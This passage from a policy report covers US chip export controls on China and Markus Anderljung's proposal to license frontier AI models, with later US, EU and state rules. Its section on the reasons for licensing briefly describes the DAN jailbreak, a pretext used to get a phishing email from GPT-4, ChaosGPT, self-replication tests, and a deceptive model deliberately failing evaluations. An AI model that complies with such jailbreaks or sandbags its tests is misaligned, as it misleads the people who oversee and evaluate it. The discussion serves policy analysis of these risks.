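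Few of these chips arrived, largely because Beijing restricted imports. Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies to buy them only if necessary. In July, Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

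Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and stopped, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping. Even at an assumed $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low, that is 120,000 chips, or a seventh of the H200s the cap allowed. The quantity was roughly as low as Heim had asked for, mostly because the Chinese government also wanted it low.

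The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies is closer to Heim's thinking, because it sets a limit on a whole cluster. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so the limit is about 2,400 A100s, roughly half the size at which Heim wanted clusters to be registered. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Lin and Heim had wanted BIS, the export-control bureau, to hire hardware experts and build up its own abilities, but according to the BIS notice, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule.

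Kevin Hassett, an adviser to Trump, said on 29 November that the US government would tighten export controls if chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

### What the controls have achieved

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim wrote that the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, although a chart in the same commentary puts the US share of world capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one. American chips are also better. Heim estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s would take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which is a real handicap for China but well short of a sixteenfold one.

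The controls don't account for all of this gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Heim had expected this, and predicted in the spring of 2025 that they would catch up within the year. He compared compute to production lines. A company with only a few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or supply many customers. Similarly, China can concentrate its chips on a few big training runs, but it will have fewer leading companies, fewer experiments and fewer users.

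This account is reasonable, but it also changes the standard for judging the controls. In 2023 Heim hoped they would make China less likely to lead in AI, so that everyone else could slow down. In 2025 he was telling policymakers to focus less on whose model was best and to use America's chips to deploy more AI "workers" across its economy. The controls have done much less for the first goal than for the second.

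### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, a model of about GPT-4's level, for $5.6 million. In January it released R1, a reasoning model, at a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's equivalent. American technology shares fell, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* went further, arguing that the shortage of chips had led the company's engineers towards more efficient methods.

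In *The Rise of DeepSeek*, Heim (2025) thought the coverage of DeepSeek had missed a good deal, and he gave the details in a version written with Sihao Huang. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that the interconnect loophole had let through. It also had 10,000 A100s from before the controls and, reportedly, 50,000 H800s. Heim and Huang thought that real restrictions had begun only in October 2023, and that the controls would be tested when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres.

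The general fall in training costs makes V3's low cost less surprising. Lin and Heim estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, rather than every year as Heim had assumed in 2023. Combined with his earlier figure for hardware improvements, this means the cost of a given result halves every six months. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so a run that cost $100 million when GPT-4 was released should have cost about $9 million by then. DeepSeek's figure is lower, but it covers only the final run and excludes salaries, failed experiments and data.

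Heim and Huang also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company needed four times the computing power to get comparable results. They presented this as a compute disadvantage caused partly by the controls, but Liang was describing a twofold gap in training efficiency and another twofold gap in data efficiency, neither of which is a shortage of chips. Another of his remarks is better evidence for their argument: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

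In response to the claim that scarcity makes engineers inventive, Lin and Heim argued that every AI company tries to save compute, and that if having less of it led to better ideas, small start-ups would be ahead of Google. Their argument counters the strong version of the claim but doesn't rule out that DeepSeek worked harder on efficiency than it would have with unlimited chips.

### Smuggling and distillation

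In May 2025 Heim noted that even the highest estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. A failure at TSMC mattered far more. The company had made about three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for a Chinese firm acting as a front for Huawei. Heim estimated that the dies together had the raw computing power of about a million H100s, more than the entire H200 cap would later allow.

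Chinese companies can also get chips without smuggling. In June 2026, American officials worried that some had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) states that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwells, but gives no source. It cites an export lawyer who thought the training might have happened in data centres outside China, the gap the November rule was meant to close.

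Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way around chip controls. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in July talks, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several.

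If the official is right, Chinese models partly reflect computing done in America, so their quality is poor evidence that chip controls have failed. That would also be a reason to expect less from the controls, because they do not stop a paying customer from saving a model's answers.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

The strongest argument against the controls is that they gave China's chipmakers customers. While Nvidia's best chips were on sale, Chinese AI companies had little reason to use Huawei's, which overheat and have weaker software. Now they have to, which gives Huawei revenue and experience. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the controls led China to speed up an already unprecedented drive for self-sufficiency. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by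 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it is serious about self-sufficiency. The controls on chipmaking machines also take sales from American toolmakers, one of the few parts of the industry where the United States still does advanced manufacturing.

Huawei's problem is making chips, which more customers won't solve. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* estimates that the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and reportedly yields about a third as many working chips. One of the two forecasts behind the CNAS figure is that Huawei will make only 300,000 910C chips in 2026 because it can't get enough memory to make more. Under those conditions, H200s would add to China's supply without taking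 much away from Huawei.

Heim accepted part of the criticism. He told ChinaTalk that Huawei would keep improving, that there was "no going back", and that Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's chips as a hedge because they couldn't tell when Washington would next cut them off. He still expected the gap to be massive. He is probably right for the next few years, but his case depends on the controls on chipmaking machines, the part he was surer of in 2023. Those controls are also under pressure. CNAS has pointed to a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells.

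## Anderljung on licensing the most capable models

When Rodriguez asked Anderljung for the biggest thing governments should do urgently, he said they should set conditions on building or releasing frontier models. Export controls restrict what China can buy, but not what American companies build or release. Anderljung said he would worry if companies developed the next generation of models, and maybe the one after, without any regulation.

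Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that governments would probably regulate particular uses of AI anyway, for example by setting requirements for anyone using it in law enforcement. He was more worried about what a new model might turn out to be able to do before anyone had decided how to use it.

### Why he wanted rules before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for starting so early. One is that developers can't tell in advance what a model will be able to do. As language models grow, they get steadily better at predicting the next piece of text, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Anderljung's example was arithmetic. A model guesses badly at sums until, at some size, it seems to learn how to add, and its score jumps. The paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute this account.

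Users also discover abilities after release. In 2023 people were using GPT-4 in AutoGPT, a program that splits a task into steps and criticises its own plans. Someone told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched for the most powerful weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb, and kept saving the same facts about it to memory. Anderljung enjoyed this, but he expected such agents to work eventually, as they now do.

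Safeguards also fail. Users got round ChatGPT's restrictions with long messages telling it that it was now DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Developers often can't tell whether a request is harmful. One of Anderljung's colleagues gave GPT-4 a politician's details, said he was a cybersecurity researcher, and asked for an email that would get the politician to click on a link, which a real researcher might also ask for.

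The third reason is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its LLaMA model. Within a week people had posted them online. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 training LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers to try to recreate ChatGPT. The team took its model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the instructions for making it are still public.

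The case for licensing is strongest when a company releases a model in good faith and somebody finds a dangerous ability months later, after the weights have been widely copied. It is weaker when customers can reach the model only through its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it. But thieves could still take the weights, possibly before release.

### Standards and duties

Anderljung's regime has three parts: standards, a part of government that can see what developers are doing, and enforcement. Standards specify what a law's vague terms require. The draft EU AI Act required "sufficiently representative" data, which means little until experts say what counts as sufficient. Food regulators similarly have to decide how many rat droppings per meal are acceptable. For visibility, companies could tell officials what they planned to train and release, and Anderljung and colleagues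 add audits and whistleblower protection. Anderljung expected voluntary compliance to help, but he thought competition would push companies to cut corners.

The standards would impose four duties on a developer. The first is to assess a model's risks before release, including whether it has dangerous abilities and how reliably people can control it. Testers try hard to make the model do something harmful. If they keep failing, that is evidence that the model can't do it, but not proof. ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, asked models to plan how to copy themselves to another server, then had them attempt the plan with a person supervising. A deceptive model would have good reason to fail deliberately. Anderljung suggested traps, such as a button that appears to let the model copy itself but does nothing. Rodriguez said that outsmarting the models would only get harder. Anderljung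 agreed, and also wanted better training methods and ways to inspect a model's internal workings.

The second duty is to let outsiders check the assessment. OpenAI had about 50 people probe GPT-4 for six months, which Anderljung called "pretty good" but probably inadequate even for GPT-4. Outside testers have skills the company lacks, and he wanted the public to have to rely as little as possible on one company's word. But outside testers can also do harm by publishing what they find. Researchers once used a drug-discovery algorithm to look for toxins, and although they withheld the toxins, their work made it known that the method plausibly works.

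Thirdly, the results have to affect whether and how the model is released. Anderljung and colleagues would put no extra restrictions on a chatbot that can answer school biology questions. They would require safeguards, perhaps including identity checks on users, for an assistant that helps develop vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the model to the public and should consider deleting it.

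Finally, the developer has to keep monitoring the model after release. The developer might run a lighter assessment every three months, since users find new techniques. It should also be able to withdraw the model quickly. Anderljung also suggested reading criminals' online forums, where people were already selling guides to using ChatGPT.

### The licences

Anderljung preferred to enforce all this by requiring a licence for the company and another for each frontier model it wanted to release. He would probably also require one for each training run. An applicant would submit its evidence to an agency, much as an aircraft manufacturer does, and the agency could send in its own experts. He also liked the idea of limiting how much larger a new model could be than the largest one already shown to be safe.

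The rules would start at 10^26 FLOP, which was probably more than anyone had then used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a formula to lower the threshold as training methods improve. They also note that developers could get around the threshold if one released a model just below it and another trained it further. They therefore consider light rules for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth as much compute.

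Heim proposed a similar pair of licences in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published. A government can't license a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to judge the developer before training, and the developer would need an "AI driver's licence". The finished model would get its own licence after testing, and cloud providers would refuse to run a model without one. Heim recognised that it would be hard to persuade people to require permission for training. The requirement makes sense only if a model can be dangerous just by existing, and he thought most people would say that a developer could train the model and not run it.

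Anderljung went further than some of his co-authors. He told Rodriguez that he felt "pretty confident" about the licensing regime and would introduce it that day if he could. Their paper presents licensing as one option, alongside a regulator that fines companies afterwards. They say governments should use licensing only for the riskiest AI activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and that applying it to the models of 2023 might be excessive. Some of the co-authors would also define the frontier differently, as any attempt to develop new and broad abilities, so that nobody has to judge how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules cover it.

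Rodriguez thought it all sounded intrusive for software. Anderljung replied that it sounds normal if you compare a frontier model to a new aircraft or power plant, and that releasing the model is a bigger decision than either. But aviation regulators can draw on decades of crashes and a settled idea of what makes an aircraft safe. Anderljung acknowledged that "to some extent we just don't know" what to require of a model, and an agency can't run a fair licensing system until it knows.

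In his own interview with 80,000 Hours, the journalist Ezra Klein argued that politicians would lose if they campaigned to slow AI down, but could win by demanding that companies meet certain conditions before releasing a product. His example was a requirement that developers be able to explain how their systems work. No developer could, so the requirement would have stopped every major system. Licensing could therefore be anything from a safety check to a ban, depending on the standards.

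### Unlicensed models and foreign markets

Anderljung expected the well-known companies to obey the law and thought unlicensed developers would be harder to deal with. He suggested asking businesses which models they use, in addition to checks by cloud providers. Licensed models could also carry a hidden mark. For example, a developer might repeat in the training data that Markus Anderljung is a leprechaun from Wales, and anyone could then identify the model by asking it who he is. An unlicensed developer who learned the phrase could presumably copy it.

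Anderljung didn't expect these measures to catch everyone. He explained their purpose by comparing AI development to crossing a minefield. The leading companies walk in front and have to find the mines before they step on them. They flag each mine for those behind, which in practice means banning the kind of model that proved dangerous. Some people will ignore the flags, and training gets cheaper, so society also has to disarm the mines by building defences against abilities that will spread anyway.

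Rodriguez asked what would happen if only the United States adopted the rules. Anderljung said they would still be valuable, partly because of the "California effect". When California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers found it easier to build cleaner cars for the whole country than to run two production lines. An AI rule could spread the same way if it covered every model sold in a large market. A rule covering only models trained in the country would be easy to avoid, because a company can train almost anywhere.

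How far a rule spreads depends on the stage of development at which it applies. A company will probably sell the same model everywhere if compliance requires a new training run, but it can sell a different version elsewhere if compliance takes only extra fine-tuning. This suggests that requirements on training would spread further than conditions on release. However, the training licence was the part of his regime Anderljung was least sure of.

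### Is it too early?

Anderljung worried that governments might adopt bad standards and then find them hard to change. In 2023 a regulator could tell companies to look for dangerous abilities but could not tell them exactly which tests to run. Asked whether he would rather have the regime that day or a year later, he leaned slightly towards waiting: "Maybe I would say a year from now, but I'm not confident." He proposed that the law set out the required results and leave the details to a regulator and technical bodies, which can revise them.

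Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has a more thorough objection, which he explained to 80,000 Hours in December 2025. He thinks the chance of superintelligence within 20 years is at least 80%, though he doubts that it would turn on humanity. He worries that early rules are hard to undo and could cause the outcome they were meant to prevent. For example, openly available models might be the best protection against a few companies becoming too powerful, or they might be terrible. Ball doesn't know which, and he doesn't want a law to settle the question by accident.

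He also pointed out that nobody knows how future models will learn while in use. The rules needn't change much if models do it by keeping more text in their context window, but the risks are quite different if they update their own weights. Such updates would be a problem for Anderljung's release licence, because the model in use would soon differ from the one the agency approved.

Wiblin replied that a government that waits for clarity may miss its chance to act, since AI will keep changing, and that early rules would let officials learn from their mistakes. Ball answered that being 60 or 70% confident in a forecast isn't enough to justify imposing policies on everyone else. He made an exception for well-defined threats, such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption.

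Ball's change of mind partly supports Wiblin. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, and was still moderately against it after late amendments. About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Ball concluded that the risks were closer than he had thought. In 2025 he supported a milder successor, SB 53. If a single release can make the risks look that much closer, a government that waits for evidence may have little time to write a law. Ball can fairly reply that California lost little by waiting, because no disaster occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented.

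Ball still dislikes compute thresholds, including the one in SB 53, and expects them to "age really poorly". According to Wiblin's summary of the episode, Ball's alternative is to regulate companies instead of models, which is fairly close to Anderljung's idea of licensing the developer. Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

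### Capture, lawsuits and other regulators

Many critics expect the big AI companies to take over whatever agency regulates them. The companies know far more than the officials, so they could steer the agency towards requirements that they can meet more easily than their competitors. Anderljung thought the fear reasonable but "a bit overblown". Any regulation creates some barriers to entry, but he thought companies could rarely bend it so far that society would be better off without it. He mentioned American boards that set electricity prices and had filled up with people from the industry, until others noticed and changed or dissolved them, though he admitted that he didn't know the history well. His main safeguard was to involve many outsiders and make decisions in the open.

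When Wiblin raised regulatory capture, Heim mostly answered that the rules would cover only a handful of companies. That protects small firms from paperwork, but it doesn't stop those companies from writing the rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although it says not every author endorses every claim.

One alternative is to spread the work among existing regulators for transport, finance and so on, since many agencies are harder to capture than one. But a general-purpose model can be dangerous before it reaches any of those industries, and many of the people who would misuse it don't work in a regulated industry.

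Another option is to let victims sue. Courts are hard to capture too. Anderljung wanted liability to play an important part, but he didn't think it would be enough. Ball agrees that it wouldn't be enough in the worst cases, and gave Wiblin the example of a terrorist who causes a pandemic. The terrorist would be liable, but suing them would do little good.

### What governments enacted

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the number Anderljung had proposed, 10^26 operations. Companies training models with more than that had to tell the federal government about the training, their security and the results of safety tests, but they didn't need permission. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

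California's SB 1047 went further. In its final form it covered models that cost at least $100 million to develop and would have made companies publish safety plans, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and also protects whistleblowers. Its main requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

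The table compares Anderljung's proposals with these rules and the EU's.

| Anderljung's proposal | 2023 executive order | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | Report test results to the government | Publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments | Required, with detailed steps |
| Outside scrutiny | Not required | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
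| Release depends on the results | No | Company explains how it decides | Company must judge the risks acceptable |
| Monitoring after release | No specific duty | Report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Continued monitoring and incident reports |
| Licence | No | No | No |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

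The state laws also face a challenge from the federal government. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by March 2026, and Jenner & Block predicted in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* that California's would be among the targets.

The EU came closest to adopting Anderljung's four duties. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of his threshold. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Anderljung helped to chair the working group on how companies should manage risk internally. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act binds every company that sells such a model in the EU, as he had recommended. A developer that signs has to send regulators a report on its model but doesn't have to wait for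 their approval. The Act doesn't require licences, so we can't infer from the code whether he still prefers them.

### Licensing without a licence

The American government has since come closer to deciding which models companies may release, without passing a law. From 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave national security agencies a much larger role. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies were to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a system through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review.

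An earlier draft of the order would have given the government access for 90 days before release. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly got the signing ceremony cancelled hours beforehand. One objection, according to Lawfare, was that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. The final order cut the period to 30 days and states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

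Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, which was already publicly available. Anthropic could comply because it had never released the weights. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, under government pressure, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that federal officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

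In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that this amounted to licensing in practice. People with very different politics had already reached that conclusion. It appears in *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball worked when Wiblin interviewed him, and in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress. The second paper also reported that officials had finished the "voluntary framework" in early August but declined to publish it.

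They are right about the effect, since the government decided who could use two companies' best models. But Anderljung wanted published standards and outside experts, and a company applying under his regime would know what it had to prove. The test under the 2026 arrangements is classified and covers only hacking, whereas he was at least as worried about biological weapons and models that escape control. Its one advantage over a compute threshold is that it measures a dangerous capability directly.

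In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the result "the worst version" of licensing and suspected a political motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what the company's models may output. Anderljung's interview dealt with companies capturing the government, but he and his colleagues also listed the opposite danger, that politicians would abuse the power to block models, and said it needed much more thorough treatment than they had given it.

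Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory without authority from Congress, and that the courts would have stopped an attempt. Courts have much less to review when a company agrees to an informal request.
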